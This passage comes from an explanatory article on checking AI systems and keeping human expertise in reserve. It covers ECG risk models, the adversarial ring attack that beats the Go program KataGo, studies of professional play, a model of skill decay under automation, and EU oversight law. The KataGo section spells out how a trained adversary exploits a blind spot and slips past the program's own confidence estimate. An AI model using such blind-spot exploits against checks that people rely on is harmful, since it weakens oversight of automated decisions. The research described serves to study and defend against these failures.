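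About a quarter of the 11,131 patients turned out to have a weak heart, far more than expected among people with normal tracings in general. All the patients were in the data because they later had an ultrasound, presumably often because something was wrong. Some of their hearts may already have been weak when the ECG was recorded. Without an ultrasound from that time, researchers can't tell whether the AI predicted a future problem or detected an existing one.

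The distinction affects how to count errors in ordinary screening. If the AI flags a patient whose ultrasound is normal, the hospital records a false alarm. But Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, report that such patients are more likely to develop a weak heart later. In the 2019 Mayo study, their risk was about four times that of patients the AI had cleared. The AI may be detecting early damage that ultrasound can't yet show, or it may be responding to age and other general risks. An ultrasound on the day of the ECG can't show which.

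Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes, is even harder to check for because it comes and goes. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Raghunath and colleagues of more than 430,000 patients. Their AI used ECGs showing a normal rhythm to predict who would develop the condition within a year, and did so better than standard risk scores. A doctor can give a flagged patient a monitor to wear, which may catch an episode, but a patient whose monitor finds nothing may still have one later.

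Waiting to see whether one person becomes ill can't show whether the AI estimated their risk correctly. If it puts someone's risk at 20% and they stay healthy, the estimate may still be right, because four out of five people with that risk should stay healthy. Analysts have to follow a large group with that score and see whether about one in five becomes ill. For a five-year prediction that takes five years, and by then the developer has probably replaced the AI.

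Hospitals can shorten the wait by running a new model on tracings from ten years ago and comparing its predictions with what happened to those patients. They must make sure none of the records were in the training data. This tests the AI only on past patients, and better treatment since then may have lowered the real risks. Checking current predictions after one year would help, but it would not reveal errors about later years.

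## Go programs beyond any human player

A game of Go has a winner within hours, while a ten-year heart prediction can take ten years to check. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

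In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Programs have become much stronger since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, said before a match against the program KataGo that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

### How KataGo chooses a move

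KataGo's neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and how likely KataGo is to win. A search then follows the promising moves and the likely replies, building a tree of possible continuations. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, and more visits generally mean stronger play. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and training adjusted the network to match the search's choice of moves and to predict who won.

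*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move. If a professional thinks one of its moves is bad, the professional has most likely overlooked something. This is Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a machine that makes better decisions than they do. The result of the game helps little in judging a single move, because KataGo can make a bad move and still beat a human.

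### A program trained to beat it

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it became good at beating KataGo without becoming good at Go. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal settings.

The adversary first won by something close to a technicality. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules for computer play. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary.

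The new adversary found a more serious fault. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Anyone who used that estimate to decide which positions to check would have skipped these.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
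|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The win rate at that setting is also uncertain, because with only 50 games the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or roughly six years on one graphics chip. The adversary is still a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page by the research team, reports that a novice on the team beat it convincingly. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo.

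Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He also won after giving a KataGo program nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that lead would almost never lose.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each step of the network's calculation passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network probably counts a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the count can go round it and include the same liberties again, which makes a group in danger look safe. Wu thinks large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000,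 so KataGo had little opportunity to learn a better method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

### Repairs that new attacks defeated

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games when that version used 4,096 visits.

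Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

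| Repaired program | Visits per move | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves a different attacker, so the table doesn't show which repairs worked better. All five attackers used rings, with variations that make little difference to a human defender. The repairs did make the attack harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research group's own summary, reports that the attacker in the second row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

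The vision transformer's losses suggest that passing information between neighbours is not the whole cause. Part of the cause could still be that rings are rare in training games, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program only against itself contributes.

A developer who tested the repaired KataGo only against the original adversary would have concluded that the fault was gone. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing an updated AI only on cases that the previous version got wrong.

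In summer 2026 KataGo's developers released a new transformer-based network. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says the new network misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack against this network. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that it would hold up, but the earlier program was weaker and trained by a different team.

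### What the search needed

People had noticed the misjudgement before the adversary exploited it. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu says people first found the problem with rings in 2020 or 2021. He tested other programs at the time, and they misjudged rings too, so comparing programs would not have exposed the fault. But Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used it to win, although enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019. The automated search then found a reliable way to steer a game from an empty board into a position that KataGo misjudged.

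Go is unusually well suited to this kind of audit. The rules determine whether a group is captured and who has won, so a computer can score millions of games without asking an expert. Each game takes only computing time, and losing harms nobody. Any position the players reach by legal moves is also a fair test.

Medicine lacks most of these conditions. A search program could alter a colonoscopy image until a detector missed the polyp, but a doctor would have to judge whether the altered image still showed a polyp and could have come from a real bowel. Doctors may not even agree on whether a patient has sepsis. An ultrasound can settle whether a heart is weak, but a computer can't order a million scans of new patients. Hospitals could search their stored cases for patterns in an AI's misses, but only among patients whose diagnosis they know.

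An automated search also doesn't show how often a fault causes harm. A Go opponent who knows about the rings can create one in every game, whereas patients don't try to fool a scanner. If a chest X-ray AI had a blind spot affecting one film in 1,000, a hospital taking 10,000 films a year could expect about ten affected films. The hospital would have to estimate that rate from its own patients.

Confirming the fault took much less skill than it would have taken to find it by outplaying KataGo. An amateur can count the liberties of a ring and see that it is about to be captured. Some expertise was still useful, because Pelrine had to work out what the adversary was doing before he could repeat it. The researchers also had to recognise that the passing trick was a minor problem and keep looking.

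### Human play since AlphaGo

Professional Go players study with AI programs, much like the residents who learned from AI feedback. They compete without AI, so their games are a record of how well they play unaided.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, they had KataGo choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. Each human move's score is 100 minus the difference between those two chances in percentage points. If KataGo's choice had a 52% chance of winning and the human's had 49%, the human's move would score 97.

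The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence differ from every earlier game in the data. Before the programs appeared, these novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterward, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, which nearly closed the gap. Small gains per move matter because each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

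The measure's main weakness is that an AI scored the moves. Professionals train with KataGo and similar programs, so some of the rise could come from players choosing moves that these programs rate above equally good ones. KataGo's estimates also come from games it played against itself, and a move that works for KataGo may lead to a position that a person can't handle. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) also reports that KataGo's evaluations of some variations on a small board have changed considerably since the 2024 edition. But results between professionals can't replace the AI's scores, because those results stay the same if everyone improves equally.

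*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups and areas depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. When this dependence is high, one move can affect several unsettled fights at once. The dependence has increased in professional games, with a peak in 2016–2019.

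However, the rise in entanglement began around 2008, years before a program could beat a top professional, so AI can't easily explain all of it. More entanglement doesn't necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games are more entangled than experts'. The researchers checked KataGo's map of who controls each part of the board against another program, Leela Zero, but Leela Zero also misjudges rings.

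### Copying an opening and understanding it

Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to explain the players' improvement on its own. About 40% of the human moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves showed a similar improvement. So did moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence should have been less useful.

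They also found improvement as late as moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence in the data, so the researchers argue that players could not have memorised the best reply. But a player can know a long sequence in one corner even when the whole-board position is new, which weakens this argument. In the second game of his 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo followed a known opening pattern for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

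That sequence settled only about a quarter of the board. At move 102, Shin Jin-seo had to decide whether to connect his stones safely or cut KataGo's central group in two. He cut, although KataGo calculated that fighting lowered his chances, and he won the game. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that in the first game he had struggled with an unfamiliar move early on and later miscalculated. Memorised openings helped him reach a good position, but he still had to read the fights himself.

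Overall, the evidence suggests that players have gained some real understanding from the programs as well as copying them. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that found players have converged on fewer patterns. This fits the rise in novel moves if professionals left the old openings and then adopted many of the same new ones. The convergence could be a problem for auditing, because people who learn from the same program may share its mistakes.

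The way people study may matter too. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) includes a check on 3,000 online chess players who had played against both people and programs. Those who used AI to analyse more of their games against programs did not clearly play better against people. Analysing more of their losses was linked to better play in one version of the check but not clearly in another. The players chose what to analyse, so this is only weak evidence that studying one's own mistakes helps.

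### A match with a two-stone start

Shin Jin-seo's match gives some evidence of human skill without relying on an AI to score moves. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, and won the series 2–1. Accounts of the games describe territorial play and ordinary fighting, not the ring attack. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered even one win a success. Park Jung-sang, a professional commentator, said that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone start would have been difficult for a human.

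Three games by one player can't establish that, and there is no way to test how the professionals of 2015 would have done against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with a two-stone head start. The Korea Baduk Association, which organised the match, could collect better evidence by keeping one version of KataGo and having many professionals play it every year with the same head start. The players would have to agree not to use the ring attack, since they could win that way without getting better at Go.

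## How much human skill to keep in reserve

Go professionals stay in practice because they compete without AI. Hospitals and software companies have no such competitions, and practising without AI takes time and money, so their managers have to decide how much skill is worth maintaining. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a way to calculate this. Their first example is a software team that relies on an automated service to check its code. If the service goes down, or the code changes in a way the service can't handle, the team has to find the errors without it.

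How much skill the team needs depends on which errors it must catch, what other evidence it has, and how long it must wait for help.

### A measure of skill that counts false alarms

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so the share of errors caught is a poor measure of skill on its own. Gan and Gan use a standard measure called the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It also takes account of the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

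d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. A reviewer who rejects the same percentage of sound work as of faulty work has a d′ of 0, however many errors they catch.

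The formula treats each piece of work as giving the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is, blurred by random noise. Faulty work gives a stronger impression on average, and d′ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations of the noise. If a second source of evidence has unrelated noise, combining the two cancels some of it out, and the squared values add:

d′² (combined) = d′² (first source) + d′² (second source)

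For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 catches 64% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Two such reviewers who pool their impressions have a combined d′ of √(4 + 4) = 2.83 and catch 88%.

Gan and Gan assume that people without special training have a d′² of 0.25. They count anything above that as skill, so a reviewer with a d′² of 2.71 has 2.46 units of skill.

### Why a better checker lowers the return on skill

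The next table uses these formulas to show what 2.46 units of skill add alongside checkers of different quality. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Automated checker | Its d′² | Errors caught without skilled staff | Errors caught with skilled staff | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.6% | 50.0% | 37.4 points |
| Weak | 2.25 | 47.5% | 72.0% | 24.5 points |
| Medium | 6.25 | 81.7% | 91.1% | 9.4 points |
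| Strong | 16 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |

The staff are equally skilled in every row, but a strong checker leaves them few errors to catch. An organisation that buys a better checker therefore benefits less from each hour its staff practise, at least while the checker works, and has a reason to cut those hours.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each organisation loses 15% of its skill per period unless it pays for practice or training. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods. Each organisation bears the full harm of every missed error and chooses the policy with the lowest total cost.

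| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These values are simulated from inputs that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and no real organisation has recorded the fall from 99.3% to 21.5%. In the simulation, the first units of training also take far fewer resources than practice. This is why the organisation with the strong checker keeps no practice, and that row could change if practice took fewer resources.

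Unlike the managers at AccComp, those in the simulation foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the strong checker is worth having. In the long run, their organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker, but during outages it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. This trade-off could suit a company that can fix a missed bug next month, but not a hospital where a miss during an outage could kill someone.

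An organisation that doesn't bear the full harm of its errors has less reason to keep human skill in reserve. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. A clinic may be in this position if the cancers it misses appear years later and other hospitals treat them.

Managers could instead require enough human skill to catch a minimum share of errors whenever the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of setting that minimum at half. The organisations with weak and medium checkers would pay nothing extra, because they already keep enough skill. The organisation with the strong checker would pay about 15% more, with its costs rising from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.203 that the organisation with the medium checker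 pays, so most of the saving from the better checker remains.

### Working out the reserve

Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to catch 90% of a certain kind of error without the AI, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The required d′ is

d′ = z(90%) − z(5%) = 1.2816 + 1.6449 ≈ 2.926.

Its square is 8.56. Subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people have leaves 8.31 units of skill, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the medium checker keeps.

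Tolerating a 20% false-alarm rate lowers the requirement for the same 90% target to 4.26 units. But if ten of every 1,000 cases contain an error, the doctors would raise about 198 false alarms per 1,000 cases instead of about 50.

The hospital also has to allow for skill that fades while it waits for help. Gan and Gan give an example in which the hospital needs one unit of skill, loses 10% each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the AI fails. If it starts with exactly one unit, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training counts. To have one unit left at the last of these points, it must start with

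1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

Applying this to the 90% target raises the starting reserve from 8.31 to about 11.4 units. Doctors with that much skill would catch about 96% of errors on the first day of the outage and 90% just before the new training took effect. If they started at 90%, they would fall to about 81% by then.

The reserve the hospital needs grows quickly with the delay before training adds skill. If that delay were ten periods, the hospital would have to start with about 2.6 times the skill it needed. It could start with less if trainees were already due to qualify during the outage, or if working without the AI kept the doctors in practice.

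Managers also need to know how long outages last, because the average share of time a checker works can be misleading. One checker might fail for a day every working week and another for ten weeks in a row each year. Both are down about a fifth of the time, but retraining that starts once the checker fails can help only in the second case.

### Testing the assumptions

The rule for adding d′² values holds only if the sources make unrelated errors. If the noise affecting the two reviewers in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5, pooling their impressions would raise the catch rate from 64% to about 75%, not 88%. Radiologists who trained on an AI's labels might share many of its errors, so a hospital that applied the rule to them and the AI would overestimate its protection. The rule also assumes that the checker gives a graded score. A polyp detector that either draws a box or doesn't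 gives the doctor less information to combine with their own impression.

The model also assumes that people improve the result while the checker works. Margondai and colleagues, citing a large meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, report that combining people with AI often gives worse results than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used older and simpler AI, and their results varied widely. But if people add nothing while the checker works, a better checker can't make their contribution less valuable. Their skill would then matter only during outages, and the main argument that a better checker leads to less skill would no longer apply.

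In other cases, skill and AI make each other more valuable. One such case follows from the mathematics when the limit on false alarms is stricter than about 2.3%. At a 1% limit, one unit of skill raises the share of errors caught by about eight points without a checker, but by about nine points alongside a weak checker that also has a d′² of 1. Very weak evidence seldom justifies an alarm under such a strict limit, so extra evidence helps more when there is already some. Gan and Gan prove that the effect disappears once the checker alone can catch at least half of the errors. The effect probably matters little for the heart-tracing AI or Epic's first sepsis model, since both raised false alarms for about one in six people without the condition.

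Complementarity could matter more when expertise helps someone interpret the AI's output. A forecaster who knows that AIFS predicts cyclones that are too weak gets more from its forecasts than someone who doesn't. An organisation can test whether the AI adds more to the d′² of its skilled staff than to that of its less skilled staff. If it does, buying a better AI may be a reason to keep more human skill.

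A bigger limitation for specialist AI is that the model assumes people know about the failure, whereas a detector that misses a polyp appears to be working normally. The 21.5% figure therefore doesn't show how many of an AI's silent errors people would catch. The model also leaves out automation bias. Gan and Gan suggest regularly scoring the checker on new cases. The organisation could then notice a drop in the checker's accuracy and know when to call on its reserve.

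Nobody yet knows how quickly people lose most of the skills that matter. The colonoscopy and pilot studies do not provide these rates, so a hospital can't look up how much skill to keep in reserve and would have to measure skill loss among its own staff.

### What the remedies cost

AI-free sessions are the most obvious way to keep skill, but patients may get worse care during them. Doctors in the 685-patient colonoscopy trial found adenomas in more patients when they used the software, though the extra adenomas were mainly small. There is little evidence that such sessions work. Pilots with more recent practice tend to fly better, but the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas in unaided work even though they worked without AI about half the time.

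Stored cases and simulators provide practice without withholding AI from a patient. According to Rosenbluth's 2025 New York Times article, *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, UC San Diego Health has invested in simulation training that could serve this purpose. Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for AI-free sessions, but it concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one for years. Simulated cases may also be less varied than real ones.

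Planted errors are known mistakes that an organisation mixes into ordinary work to see who catches them. A hospital could add old scans with confirmed tumours to a radiologist's list and alter the AI's output so that it reports nothing. Most of the work is in preparing the cases and making sure that nobody acts on a fake result. Because readers don't know which cases are planted, the results reflect their usual effort and any automation bias as well as their skill. If a reader caught 70% of 50 planted cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The results don't measure how well readers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Software testers already plant faults to evaluate their tests, but that doesn't show that the method keeps human reviewers skilled.

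Periodic unaided tests measure ability more directly, and they require only reading time and cases with reliable answers. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, Gan and Gan estimate a standard error of about 0.8 for a typical reviewer's d′² in the organisation with the medium checker. That is precise enough to distinguish the reviewer's 2.71 from the 8.56 needed for the 90% target, but far too imprecise to detect the 0.37 lost in one period without practice. A department could detect such a loss by averaging the results of about 50 people tested twice, provided their measurement errors were independent. The tests would not maintain anyone's skill unless the organisation acted on the results, and an easy pass mark would defeat their purpose.

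Keeping a small group of specialist auditors in practice costs much less than keeping a whole workforce in practice. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance. They distinguish finding errors from taking over when the AI fails, and a small group is much better suited to finding errors. In a hospital that needs 20 radiologists to read all its scans, one radiologist could check the AI by independently reading a random 5% of them, but could still read only 5% if the AI failed completely. A small group is also vulnerable to retirements. In British cervical screening, many of the most senior slide readers expect to retire soon.

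A second independent system can replace much of the human reserve if it keeps working when the first one fails. If its d′² is 6.25, like the medium checker's, the human skill needed to catch 90% of errors falls from 8.31 units to 2.06. The organisation has to buy and maintain the system and show that it makes different errors, which is hard with two similar AIs. Several Go programs misjudged the same rings, and AI weather models tended to fail on the same record-breaking events. A different kind of measurement, such as an ultrasound to check an AI that reads heart tracings, is more likely to be independent.

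An organisation that suspends its service when the AI fails needs almost no reserve of skill, though someone still has to notice the failure. Suspension is low-risk for a clinic that can postpone routine colonoscopies for a few days, but a hospital can't delay treating patients with suspected sepsis. The alternative is to keep the service running, treat more cases as suspicious and investigate them. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets the organisation with the strong checker catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage, instead of 21.5%, but it would need enough staff to handle the extra alarms.

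An organisation that doesn't know how skilled its staff are should probably start with unaided tests and planted errors. These cost less than keeping everyone in practice, and they can show whether more expensive measures are necessary. There is no good evidence that any of these remedies preserves the ability to find a specialist AI's errors. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which teams receive a new checker in random order, and researchers randomly assign some of the teams to extra training. If the trained teams stayed good at finding errors while the others got worse, that would be strong evidence for the training.

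### When to let a skill go

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen to fix complications. But surgical technology improved, and 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

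In the model's terms, the required reserve fell because another way of handling the failure became good enough, which is a sound reason to stop maintaining a skill. But Chehade was recalling his own experience and gave no complication rates, and since he said "many" complications rather than all, some may still need open surgery. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) argues that surgeons should remain able to operate without a robot in case it fails during a procedure. A hospital might meet that need with a few surgeons on call who practise open surgery, if they could reach the patient in time.

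Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Association of American Medical Colleges that he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. He also said that many doctors today would struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs as doctors did in the 1700s, without a stethoscope. He is more cautious about AI, because a doctor who has come to depend on it may move to a hospital that doesn't have it.

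Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital London, told Rosenbluth that medical AI differs from these older tools because it needs lasting human supervision. Developers train an AI on data from a particular time, and it may perform worse as conditions change. Even different overhead lighting can make its results badly wrong. "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" he asked. TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* reports that Ashish Atreja, who runs a health AI company, also says that models drift after hospitals install them, and that most organisations have no way to monitor them continuously.

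Ahmad's argument is a good reason for somebody to keep the skill, but it doesn't show that every doctor must. A few experts could detect a gradual decline by regularly testing the AI on new cases. But if new lights in one endoscopy room suddenly disrupted the detector, those experts would be too late to help, and the doctor holding the camera would have to notice. Letting doctors lose the ability to spot polyps is therefore riskier than letting them lose the ability to read a map, at least until hospitals have another way to find the polyps the detector misses.

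Even if AI outperformed doctors on average, hospitals would still need a reliable way to discover which patients it had failed. Some people nonetheless expect human checking to become unnecessary in much of medicine. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a 2026 opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* which argues that AI alone will probably outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI at the cognitive parts of medicine. The investor Vinod Khosla and the chief executive of Curai Health are among its authors, some of whom may therefore have a commercial interest in that outcome.

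Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told Newsweek's health summit that part of his job is to decide which skills clinicians need to retain. For each skill, a hospital could ask what would happen if the AI suddenly stopped working and who would notice if its output were wrong. The hospital can safely let the skill go if it has good answers to both questions that don't depend on clinicians still having that skill.

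### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI but doesn't say how overseers should keep their skills. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

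These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

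The same regulation weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The change matters less here than it might seem, because knowing how AI works doesn't enable someone to spot a flat polyp.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how an organisation should verify that they could cope if an automated part of the system became unavailable. A hospital might appoint an experienced endoscopist who is fully competent when the software arrives, but the Act gives it no test of whether the same doctor is still competent five years later.

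Gan and Gan suggest adapting the rules for reactor operators. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take regular unaided tests, and anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision before checking alone again. The minimum would depend on the share of errors reviewers need to catch, not on a fixed number of hours. European regulators could ask for evidence of this when the oversight duties take effect, but they would first have to decide which errors overseers must be able to catch and how often.
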